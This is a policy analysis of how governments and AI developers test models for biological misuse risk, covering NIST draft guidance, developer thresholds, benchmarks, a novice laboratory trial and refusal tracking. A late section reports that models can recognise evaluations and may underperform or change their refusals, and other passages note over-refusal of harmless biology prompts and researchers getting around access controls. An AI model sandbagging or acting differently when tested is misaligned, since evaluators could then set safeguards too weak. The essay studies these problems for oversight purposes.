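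Different tests of the same model can give conflicting results, and so can different ways of grading the same test. The institute wants evaluators to disclose these conflicts and the number of times they ran each test. When results conflict, it advises them to put more weight on avoiding the mistake of concluding that a model lacks a worrying ability. This policy will produce more false alarms, some of which will lead to restrictions on useful research, but the institute justifies it by the size of the possible harm.

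Appendix D phrases most of these requests as things organizations "can" specify, so a company that leaves out its sample size hasn't departed from the guidance. The guidance also lets evaluators withhold sensitive details from the public and share them with a smaller group.

### Comments on the first draft and the changes that followed

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the announcement of the second draft, describes five main changes:

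- A new appendix on ways of measuring misuse risk, which includes the five task relations.
- Two further appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber misuse.
- More emphasis on marginal risk.
- Changes to make the guidance useful to developers of open models and proportionate for them.
- Advice for other organizations in the AI supply chain, such as cloud providers and app stores.

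Almost everything specific to biosecurity evaluations therefore arrived with the second draft.

Industry groups were concerned that the institute was recommending practices that nobody yet knew how to carry out well. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) wanted the institute to give technical guidance where it could and to label the remaining practices "aspirational". Abbate and Lekas, writing for SIIA, still broadly supported the first draft. They called it an important first step and praised its clear account of the difficulties, including that of predicting what a model will be able to do.

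The second draft met this request only partly. The institute didn't attach the label to individual practices, but it conceded in a footnote that some objectives may be difficult to achieve fully with current science, and that following the practices may only bring a developer closer to them. A label on each practice would have been more useful, because an inexperienced developer can't easily tell from a general footnote that designing a good benchmark is routine work while testing safeguards convincingly is still a research problem.

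SIIA also objected that the first draft treated all dual-use models alike. In the second draft, the institute acknowledged that how developers carry out the practices may depend on their size and resources. It also offered cheaper options, such as comparison with models that others have already tested.

The Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, was concerned about what happens after a model is released. In *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the center called for a way to report misuse incidents and for attention to networks of AI systems, through which misuse can spread. It also wanted the institute to separate predictable risks from those that depend on context, as with chatbots. The second draft includes a practice on reporting misuse incidents to other developers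 and incident databases, but none of the 20 practices is specifically about networks of AI systems.

Open models raise a particular difficulty because developers can't take back published weights. The AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta launched in 2023 to promote open AI, sent detailed comments in September 2024 and reported that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The second draft addresses developers of both open and closed models. It suggests releasing a model in stages, for example by offering it through the company's own servers first and publishing the weights only after seeing how people use it. This allows some evidence of misuse to emerge while the developer can still respond.

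### Why there is no final version

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 five days after the second draft came out. The order had directed NIST to write such guidance and supplied the draft's definition of a dual-use foundation model. NIST kept the comment period open until March 15, 2025, as planned. *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker, lists no steps after the comment period closed.

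NIST's publications also suggest that work on AI 800-1 has stopped. In its March 2026 presentation, NIST listed the AI evaluation guidelines that CAISI had published or was preparing, but did not include AI 800-1. NIST's list of CAISI news and updates, which runs to late November 2026, includes the second draft but no final version. NIST doesn't appear to have formally withdrawn the draft.

The change of administration is the most likely explanation, though only a partial one. Most of the projects in the March presentation are tied to a recommendation in Trump's AI Action Plan. But the plan also calls for evaluations of national security risks, and CAISI was still testing models for dual-use abilities in biology and chemistry. Guidance on such testing would have fitted the new priorities well enough.

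The lack of a final version makes little legal difference, because that version would also have been voluntary. But a legislator or procurement officer who needs a standard to cite will hesitate to choose an unfinished draft from a previous administration. The draft's statements about what models can do are also aging, because they describe the models of 2024, though much of its advice on study design should last.

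### What later NIST documents took over

In January 2026, NIST published a separate draft, AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks for language models, the first of the four types of test in the older guidance. The draft is for technical staff who evaluate AI systems and gives advice on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledged that benchmarks can't meet every objective and asked commenters when other kinds of test would be more useful. Its announcement of the draft doesn't mention biology or chemistry.

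AI 800-3 deals with the statistics of benchmark scores. NIST used results from 22 leading language models to show that a more elaborate statistical method can often measure a score's uncertainty more precisely, which would help an evaluator whose result falls close to a threshold. However, the study's three benchmarks test general knowledge and reasoning, not biosecurity. AI 800-4, which NIST (2026) published in March, reviews how organizations monitor AI systems after release and why this is difficult. It overlaps with the older draft's objective of watching for misuse.

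In August 2026 NIST proposed a four-stage process for designing tests of any AI system, from simple statistical models to agents, in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*. Organizations can adapt the process to their own goals. A biosecurity evaluator could use it to plan a set of tests, but would have to supply the threat profiles and the knowledge of biology.

NIST's November 2026 draft on uplift, SP 2400-801, is the closest successor to the chemical and biological appendix. It covers the type of test that NIST's AI center had considered more reliable than expert assessment. Comments are open until late February, so a final version is unlikely before spring 2027.

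Judging by their published descriptions, none of these documents replaces Appendix D as a guide to chemical and biological misuse. NIST also has no separate document on expert assessment or safeguard tests, and international guidance doesn't fill the gap on safeguard tests. In July, NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI testing bodies, published a best-practice document on automated evaluations that excludes safeguard testing. For tests of AI agents, that document refers readers to other work, including NIST AI 800-2.

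Some of the cooperation that Appendix D describes has gone ahead without finished guidance. Scale AI signed a research agreement with NIST's AI center (CAISI) in February 2025, and the agreement's first product was DualChem, a chemistry benchmark. Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, explains that CAISI and other government experts informed the benchmark's scope and question categories, while Scale contributed its evaluation experience.

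## Choosing which risks to test and which results should count as dangerous

Before a biosecurity evaluation can lead to action, someone has to decide which harms matter most, which model capabilities could contribute to them, and which test results would be bad enough to act on. Melissa Hopkins recommends that CAISI follow roughly this order, ranking biological risks by their outcomes, identifying the capabilities of concern tied to the worst ones, and then building tests for those capabilities. NIST's draft guidance leaves the threshold for action to each developer.

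Deciding which capabilities matter is mostly a scientific question. A virologist can judge whether an ability would help someone cause a particular harm, and an experiment can prove the virologist wrong. The other two decisions also depend on values, because data alone can't settle whether a tiny chance of a pandemic is worse than a larger chance of a poisoning that kills 60 people, or how much useful research to restrict to prevent one dangerous release. Pannu and colleagues want developers to be able to tell when a model has reached a "scientifically agreed-upon threshold of unacceptable risk". Scientists can agree on how large a risk is, but they have no special authority to decide whether other people should accept it.

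### The argument for putting pandemics first

Researchers at Johns Hopkins have argued in several publications that government should test for pandemic-level risks before any others. These publications include the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), which answers the U.S. AI Safety Institute's questions about chemical and biological models.

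Hopkins warns that CAISI would struggle to pay for dozens of slow, expensive evaluations covering many kinds of biological risk, and that such a program could drift toward less serious harms. The concern about funding is hard to dispute, since CAISI has $10 million a year for all its work, including cybersecurity.

The second premise is that nobody can test for every harm, because almost any biological ability an AI model has could contribute to some accident or crime. So an agency has to rank harms, but this premise doesn't show which should come first.

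Pannu and colleagues rank the risks using the third premise, that the worst outcomes matter most. They point out that a toxin, or a disease that doesn't spread between people, can kill many people but is self-limiting. A transmissible pathogen can keep spreading, overwhelm hospitals and force governments to adopt containment measures that also do harm. They give similar priority to comparable outbreaks in animals and plants. They acknowledge that traditional biosafety practice pays more attention to common, less serious accidents, but note that a 2024 US policy on high-risk research also gave potential pandemic pathogens the closest oversight.

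The conclusion also assumes that pandemics are likely enough for their severity to outweigh their rarity, a fourth premise that gets less attention. Suppose one kind of attack would kill a million people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening this year, while another would kill 50 and has a 1 in 2 chance. The expected deaths are 100 and 25, so the rarer attack comes first. If the rarer attack's chance is really 1 in 100,000, its expected deaths fall to 10 and the order reverses. Probably nobody can estimate the true chance of a deliberate pandemic to within a factor of ten. An agency could still put pandemics first because it considers a global catastrophe worse than the same number of deaths spread over many small attacks, a value judgment that many people would share.

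### Likelier harms and unforeseen ones

One objection is that chemical attacks and other smaller-scale harms may be more likely, and that AI models may help more with those. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, gives this some support. ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The researchers compared attack plans that non-experts wrote with and without an AI model. Experts sometimes rated the instructions in the model-assisted plans as equal to an expert's, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Tests limited to pandemic risks would have missed this result. One study of written plans provides little evidence about which attacks are likely, but it suggests that a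 model may help most in an area where the worst possible harm is far smaller than a pandemic.

The objection is weaker if "first" only sets the order of work and doesn't exclude other harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes this approach. The company's safeguards mainly target biological and chemical threats, but it gives priority to testing biological capabilities because biological threats could do more harm. CAISSI also lists chemical weapons as a priority, and its first joint benchmark with Scale AI was about chemistry.

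Another objection is that a short list of harms will miss new ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their policies concentrate on categories chosen in advance. A government list that started with the same categories would share this weakness. An agency could reduce it by reserving part of its budget for experts to explore models without a fixed list, and revising its priorities when they find new risks.

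The Johns Hopkins argument for concentrating on the worst outcomes works better as advice to a small public agency than as a rule for everyone. Hopkins notes that the leading companies already run many varied biosecurity tests, so they would still be checking for other harms if CAISSI concentrated on the worst ones. University laboratories that build biological AI models usually have no comparable testing program, so a harm that the government leaves out may go untested in their models.

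### From harms to capabilities of concern

Many older biosecurity rules are based on lists of dangerous pathogens. The lists are easy to follow, and Pannu and colleagues still consider them useful for controlling who can obtain physical samples. For AI evaluations, they recommend testing for capabilities that are dangerous regardless of the organism, such as designing virus variants that escape immunity, rather than relying on such lists. Modern biotechnology can combine parts of different organisms, so a model could help make something that isn't on any list, and evaluators could become less watchful after a model passes a list-based test.

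Knowing how a virus might escape immunity is useful to vaccine developers as well as attackers, and this overlap makes biological models hard to judge. Batalis and Venkatram (2024), in *RFI Response*, a submission from Georgetown's CSET, argue that every chemical or biological AI model is dual-use, so testing whether one could produce something harmful is unlikely to be informative. Their example is a model that makes proteins more stable. The same physics applies to research proteins, medicines and toxins, so a model that can improve the first two can also improve the third. A low score on the harmful task might only mean that the model is bad at stabilizing proteins.

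Comparing a model's scores on harmful and harmless tasks would help separate these explanations. But a threshold would still be awkward, because the models most useful for medicine would tend to score well on both kinds of task and cross it first. Pannu and colleagues are more optimistic that tests can be narrow enough to let beneficial research continue. Neither side had much evidence, since hardly anyone had tested such models at the time.

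### How Anthropic and OpenAI word their thresholds

No US agency has published a biological threshold for AI models, so companies write their own. The table compares the latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) with the governance framework OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Gives novices with a basic relevant background meaningful help that enables them to create a known chemical or biological threat |
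| Higher threshold | Lets a well-funded team develop a novel weapon without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole technical process without human intervention |
| Scale of harm | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse (higher threshold only) | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident (whole framework) |
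| Baseline for comparison | The best AI models of 2023 (higher threshold only) | Tools available in 2021 (lower threshold only) |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI, through a "holistic judgment" of the evidence |

OpenAI and Anthropic both separate helping novices with known weapons from helping skilled people with new ones, but they describe the scale of harm very differently. OpenAI uses a figure of 50 deaths to decide which risks its framework covers, so a fairly small chemical attack could count. Anthropic's threshold is higher, and in practice it applies mostly to biology, because few chemical attacks could do as much harm as COVID-19, which killed millions of people. Anthropic's policy therefore comes close to adopting the Johns Hopkins ranking.

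The fixed baselines show the total change since 2021 or 2023, however small the step from one model to the next. But a model can cross the threshold while adding almost nothing to what competing products already offer. Anthropic deals with this separately, by requiring additional approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust when its decision to go ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

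Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's policy specifies how much help is too much. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch complained that the lower biological threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on severe risks, could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. OpenAI's governance framework doesn't give a share either, and Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" is equally vague. Stelling and colleagues reviewed versions from before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and found that all 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. OpenAI's wording may change. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August 2026 that the company was revising the *Preparedness Framework* after a model came close to the framework's critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

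Anthropic's early documents were more specific. According to Pannu and colleagues, they suggested that a model would cross the line if using it improved accuracy on a set of weapons-related questions by 25% compared with using Google alone. In October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because they could miss new risks or lead to too much caution. In a February post explaining the latest rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that preset capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. The results of an extensive laboratory trial it supported were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

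Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 without proof that its models had crossed the threshold. OpenAI has also treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. In effect, these developers presume that their most capable models are over the lower threshold unless they can show otherwise. Crossing it doesn't prevent a release. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that Anthropic commits to keeping its protections at the chemical and biological thresholds at least as strong as they are now, whatever its competitors do. Those protections include filters, access controls and security measures.

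### Who should set the threshold

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defers to a government threshold. OpenAI considers feedback from the US government and the European Commission "where appropriate", and it uses a US government category of especially dangerous biological agents as a yardstick for its higher threshold. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough. National regulators could eventually do this, and standards bodies and auditors could start sooner through voluntary arrangements.

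Anthropic can currently change its own risk thresholds. In May 2026 it revised its higher chemical and biological threshold, saying that the new wording better matched the threat it was concerned about. The company published the change but did not need approval from any public body.

Most of the people who would be worst harmed by a badly chosen threshold are not the developer's customers or shareholders. Elected governments therefore have a better claim than developers to decide how much harm is intolerable and how small its probability must be, while biologists and evaluators have the better claim to decide which capabilities and test results indicate that the probability is too high. A government could still choose a threshold badly, and its threshold could be short-lived, as was the reporting threshold for biological models in President Biden's executive order.

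### Triggers and numbers agreed in advance

Panjabi wants each trigger to be an observable event paired with a specific action. He describes a night in 2023, when he worked at the White House and the national security adviser asked him whether to immediately brief the president about bird flu in a Cambodian village, where it had infected a father and killed his daughter. Panjabi told him to wait, because his team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would signal an emergency, and data from nearby hospitals didn't suggest it. The trigger kept officials from overreacting, and it would also have made a real outbreak harder to dismiss.

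For AI, Panjabi proposes three triggers:

- Evidence that someone without advanced training used AI to solve laboratory problems that used to require expert judgment. This calls for independent testing of models before release.
- An order for a worrying AI-generated sequence at a DNA supplier or automated laboratory. This calls for ways to trace the output of biological design tools.
- Proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. This calls for wider screening by DNA suppliers and automated laboratories.

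He deliberately leaves out a model answering a dangerous question, because an answer doesn't provide the skill or equipment to use it.

The AI triggers are less clear than the one for bird flu. Health officials broadly know how to look for sustained spread between people, but "substantially reduced" could cause the same arguments as Anthropic's "significantly help". Some of the evidence might also appear only after a model is in public use, too late for pre-release testing. Governments would do better to adopt the independent testing now and use the triggers for stronger measures.

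Gupta and colleagues propose a more quantitative approach. Before a study begins, evaluators would define who counts as a non-expert, which scenarios are serious enough to include, and what result in a statistical comparison with public tools would count as material uplift. The Amazon study included only scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties. Setting these rules in advance would prevent a company from choosing a convenient definition after seeing the results and make studies by different companies easier to compare.

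Numerical thresholds still require value judgments, such as choosing 100 casualties rather than 50 or 10,000. Statistical significance depends partly on the number of participants, so a very large study could detect an improvement too slight to matter. A threshold therefore needs a minimum effect size as well as a significance test, and choosing that size is another judgment about acceptable risk.

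### Which biological AI models a public body should offer to test

Biological AI models are numerous, and many come from university groups without safety staff. Pannu and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act also excludes models used only for scientific research. CAISSI couldn't test them all, and testing most of them would not be worth the expense.

In 2024 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security suggested closer scrutiny of a model if its developer claims it has a capability of concern, if it was trained on highly sensitive biological data, or if its training used more than 10^23 computing operations, the threshold in Biden's order. In her 2025 guide, Hopkins added how general the model is, how well it works with other models and how independently it can act. She wanted CAISI to approach the developers of the few models that qualified and offer to help test them under its voluntary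 agreements.

Computing power is the easiest of these to check, but a crude measure. The center itself expected the figure to need regular revision as better chips and methods reduced the computing needed for the same ability. Developers' claims are easy to collect because scientists usually describe what a model can do when they publish it, but some might describe their models more modestly if those descriptions started to attract government attention.

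Training data is probably the most informative criterion. The center describes how the developers of ESM3, a protein model, compared versions trained with and without certain viral data. The version without the data did worse on viral proteins but not unduly worse on others. Batalis and Venkatram object that, beyond a small set of obviously risky data, drawing the line will be "subjective and imprecise", and that removing data can make models less useful for research. This is a strong argument against broad restrictions on data, but it matters less for deciding whom to offer a test, because a mistake would only mean some wasted staff time and an unnecessary email.

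Neither set of criteria includes the developer's plans for release, which should count heavily. Academic norms favor publishing code and weights, and an evaluation finished a month after publication would be too late to prevent misuse of the published model, though it might inform the next project. Evaluating a model that stays on its developer's servers is less urgent because the developer can still restrict access to it.

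An agency could apply these criteria in two steps. The center recommends "review-based" assessments, in which experts judge the risk without testing the model's outputs, to identify the few models that need full evaluation. For those, it wants the government or a third party to provide a standard set of tests, so that laboratories don't each have to invent their own. A small team might welcome free help from specialists, but it would have good reason to ask first what would happen if the results were bad. It could lose a publication, and the center leaves the consequences to a later process for deciding on access and controls.

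## What different kinds of test can and cannot show

Agreeing on a threshold achieves little if the test measures the wrong thing. A test is valid for a purpose if its results support the conclusion people draw from them. For example, a written exam on road signs is a valid test of whether someone knows the signs but a poor test of whether they can park.

Biosecurity evaluations aim to judge whether a model could contribute to real-world harm, but nobody can test this directly because attacks are rare and evaluators can't stage one. For a model to contribute to an attack, it has to contain useful knowledge, a user has to extract that knowledge in a form they can follow, and the user then has to do the physical work. Any conclusion about harm depends on assumptions about whichever of these steps a test leaves out. Benchmarks cover the start of this sequence. Laboratory trials cover more of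 it, but with volunteers who mean no harm. Usage records from released models can show who is trying to do worrying work, but only on monitored platforms.

### Benchmarks and saturation

Many biology benchmarks have become too easy for the best models. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that leading models were already outperforming experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. If one model answers 96 of 100 questions correctly and its successor answers 98, the difference may be due to two badly worded questions, even if the newer model is far more useful in a laboratory.

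A saturated benchmark also can no longer rule out an ability, which is the most valuable use of a benchmark. Anthropic found this when its models began to pass most of its quick biology tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organization in Massachusetts, reported mixed changes on its benchmarks and no distinct step up from earlier models in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The model's biological abilities may have barely changed, or some of the benchmarks may have little room left to show an improvement.

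Harder questions would fix saturation for a while, but a high score could still overstate practical ability. Experts write most benchmark questions in technical language, and a model can usually answer each in a single reply. Hong and colleagues point out that novices may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Some laboratory skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are also hard to learn from text.

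### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

To find out how much models help in practice, Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research organization Active Site, ran what was then the largest public trial of its kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model a dual-use virology workflow. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block hazardous requests, so the trial tested their capabilities. Participants had safety training and a short course on using AI models, but nobody taught them the laboratory work. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

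The main outcome was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the models didn't help. The researchers had planned the trial on the assumption that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. Far fewer did, and by their own estimate the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Several other results favored the AI group:

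- It had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group, which just missed statistical significance.
- A larger share of the group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.
- When the researchers pooled the evidence, they estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 times, a reduction of about a quarter, to 2.62 times.

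The researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. Its upper limit is probably the most useful number for policy. It suggests that mid-2025 models didn't make an average novice three or four times as likely to succeed at tasks like these. The analysis can't rule out a large benefit for a few talented people, because hardly anyone in either group finished.

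The participants' behavior helps explain why models with expert-level benchmark scores didn't give expert-level help. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but on a task that required exact technical details, they often got them wrong. Two in five members of the AI group never uploaded a photo of their work for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

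In some ways, the trial made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the workflow into separate tasks. But it may also have understated what AI can do now. Most participants had just four hours of training in using models, and the two newest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available only in the trial's last weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic have released several generations of models since then. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, and the trial can't show how much the models of late 2026 would help a novice.

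### Refusals change after release

The main public evidence on safeguards comes from a benchmark that SecureBio researchers published in July 2026. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, tested 52 models from ten developers on 542 prompts, asking each prompt ten times. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts and sorted them into three tiers:

- 249 prompts about the narrow range of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, which a model should refuse for almost everyone.
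- 149 prompts about research with both beneficial and harmful uses, which a model should refuse for the public but could answer for verified scientists.
- 144 prompts about harmless biology, some of it close to the boundary, which a model should always answer.

The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the 398 prompts in the first two tiers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most, and every open-weight model refused less than half. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. Without the harmless tier, a model could get a perfect score by refusing to discuss biology.

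The scores also changed quickly. Marshall and colleagues retested four leading models in early July, weeks after the first run, using the same prompts and grading. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen by 28 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15 and Grok 4.20's by 12. Only Claude Opus 4.8 was stable. Gemini's refusals had come from the model itself in the first run, but almost all now came from a filter in front of it, so Google had probably changed the filter and not the model.

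SecureBio has since started to run the benchmark regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the share of harmless prompts Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% on October 29 to 56.7% on November 5, while its refusals of hazardous prompts barely changed. Over roughly a month, Grok 4.7's refusals of hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80%. System cards cover safeguards only around the time of release, so Grok's would not show this drop, and a government office that tested models only before release would miss it too. A public agency could cheaply repeat a fixed set of prompts every few weeks without special access to the model.

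BioTIER measures a model's refusal policy, not how much its answers would help anyone. A wrong answer to a hazardous prompt counts against a model as much as a correct one. The prompts are in English, each stands alone, and none tries to trick the model, so a high score doesn't show that safeguards would withstand a determined user. One model's refusals also offer the public limited protection if other models answer freely. The least cautious model tested, which anyone can download, gave a substantive answer to 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts in most attempts.

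A model's rank depends on which other models the evaluator includes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, gives Beam a refusal score of 64.6%, second among 13 models. About 20 models in SecureBio's larger comparison scored higher.

### OpenAI's biology tests of GPT-6.2

Companies have responded to saturated benchmarks by testing whether models can do research. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, divides its biology evaluations into those for the "High" threshold, those for the "Critical" threshold and others for information only. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the descriptions of four newer exercises, each of which OpenAI calls exploratory or a pilot.

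| Exercise | What it involved | Limits as evidence of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bio-Probe | The model predicted which hypotheses an experiment would support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics | Few experiments, and predicting a result doesn't require doing the laboratory work |
| EUREKA-Bench | The model developed new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology, which OpenAI graded separately for accuracy and novelty | Scientific creativity is only a proxy for the ability to find new threats |
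| Simulated laboratory work | The model planned and carried out weeks of simulated work on three harmless organisms without human guidance | Assumes an advanced, well-equipped facility |
| Expert red-teaming | Two experts in pandemic science tried to draw sensitive ideas out of a version without safeguards | Two people, using short and open-ended prompts |

A model can score well on published questions because the answers were in its training data. Bio-Probe avoids this problem by using experimental results that the scientists never published. Relying on unpublished results limits the size of the test, and with only 21 experiments, a few lucky guesses could noticeably change the score.

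The simulated laboratory work is closer to what the "Critical" threshold describes, which includes a model completing the technical process on its own. But OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a threshold for a concerning result. A model that succeeds in a simulation might also still fail with real equipment and cells.

The two experts concluded that the model was weak at coming up with biological threats from vague requests and had trouble turning familiar biology into new scenarios. This is reassuring about novices who hope the model will supply a dangerous idea. It is less relevant to trained scientists who already have an idea and want help developing it, because the experts deliberately kept their prompts vague. OpenAI's higher threshold is partly about experts, so a test in which specialists guide the model closely would better show whether the model reaches it.

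### What Anthropic found in its users' activity

Evaluations can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that anyone would use that ability. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases from the preceding months in which people used its Claude models for work that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic believed this was the first account by a private company of possible misuse of its own platform for that purpose. The users were working scientists, in several cases with links to state or military research, in places where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm, and most of the work had a plausible medical purpose.

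The models' help varied from case to case. In one case, filters on the stronger models had led a researcher to use the weakest ones, and Anthropic judged their help to be mainly clerical. In another, a much stronger model drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. Filters barely affected two of the cases, because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from getting help with known weapons rather than scientists from studying new molecules.

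Anthropic concludes that the cases are evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude" but of state-linked researchers getting around its access controls to do dual-use work. That seems a fair reading, although outsiders can't check it. The company selected its most notable cases, found only what its monitoring could detect, and can't see what people do with downloaded models. The cases therefore don't show how common such activity is, though a separate 30-day search gives some indication. It found about 35 research efforts associated with what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions, and most were ordinary civilian science.

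Anthropic's cases suggest that threat profiles should include skilled scientists who use a model to save time, a benefit that a trial with undergraduates can't measure. All of the scientists in those cases already had relevant training, and some probably had laboratories. Other work has focused on less-skilled users. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that more than 100 national security experts in a recent survey saw AI's main threat as lowering the barrier for less-skilled actors and states, and Hong and colleagues studied novices. Novices may still pose a threat that Anthropic's cases don't show, because a company may find it easier to notice a research program than one person asking a few questions.

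### When a model recognizes a test

All tests of a model rely on it behaving as it would in ordinary use. That assumption is getting weaker, because models can sometimes recognize a test. A typical test prompt lacks the mistakes and digressions of a real conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test or its grading instead of the task. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding of more signs that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra could detect when it was being evaluated.

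On a capability test, a model that recognizes it is being tested might perform below its real ability. This is the more dangerous error, because the developer could then choose safeguards that are too weak. On a safeguard test, the model might refuse more often than it would for a customer, which would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. It might also treat a hazardous question as a harmless exercise, answer it, and make them look weaker. An evaluator who sees only the score can't tell which of these, if any, has happened.

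The GPT-6 card discusses metagaming under alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and not under biology, so the size of any effect on biosecurity scores is uncertain. Some evidence is also less exposed to metagaming. A filter that runs outside the model generally applies the same rules to a test prompt and a customer's prompt. The novices in the Active Site trial spent eight weeks asking questions about work they were actually doing, so their prompts would have been hard to distinguish from ordinary use. For cheaper tests, evaluators could place the questions inside realistic conversations. OpenAI already does something similar when it simulates traffic from its coding agent to forecast misbehavior.

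### Whether government should pay for trials with people

An agency could use expensive laboratory trials to find out which cheap benchmarks best predict real help to users. It would run trials with several models, give the same models a range of benchmarks, and compare the results. Evaluators could then run the most predictive benchmarks on new models in a few days. Marshall and colleagues make the related point that refusal benchmarks and uplift studies are complementary, since trials are too expensive, slow and ethically constrained to replace tests of the model alone.

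The argument for public funding is that every developer and regulator could use the results, while a company acting alone would bear the whole cost. Industry does fund some of this work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helped fund the Active Site trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design. However, the trial wasn't suitable for calibrating benchmarks, because participants could switch between models whenever they liked and the outcome can't be matched to a particular model's scores.

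A trial built for calibration would also need to be much larger. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a standard sample-size calculation shows that the trial would need around 300 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The Active Site trial had about a quarter as many per group, and each additional model would need its own group. Using easier tasks or intermediate steps as the main outcome would reduce the number needed but make the trial somewhat less realistic. Even one such trial could be a serious expense for NIST's AI testing center, which has a small budget.

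The main objection to these studies is that they are out of date by the time they appear. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. The laboratory trial that Anthropic supported had the same problem. Calibration only partly solves this, because a relationship measured on older models may not hold for a model that scores higher than any of them, which is the kind officials will worry about most.

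This is a good reason not to make a release decision wait for a trial, but a weaker reason not to run one, because some of the results stay useful after the model is replaced. The success rate of people working without AI will change slowly, and so will what we know about where most beginners fail. An agency could also keep a laboratory, a set of tasks and an approved protocol ready, and add a group of participants whenever an important model appears. Medical researchers run continuing trials of this kind to compare new treatments. The agency would not have to design each study from scratch, though participants would still need weeks to do the work.

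Cheaper studies can fill part of the gap. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used eight benchmarks to test people working on a computer, rather than models alone. Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. This design can measure whether novices can get good answers from a model. Comparing the results with those of a laboratory trial would help show how much of the difficulty lies in using the model and how much in the physical work.

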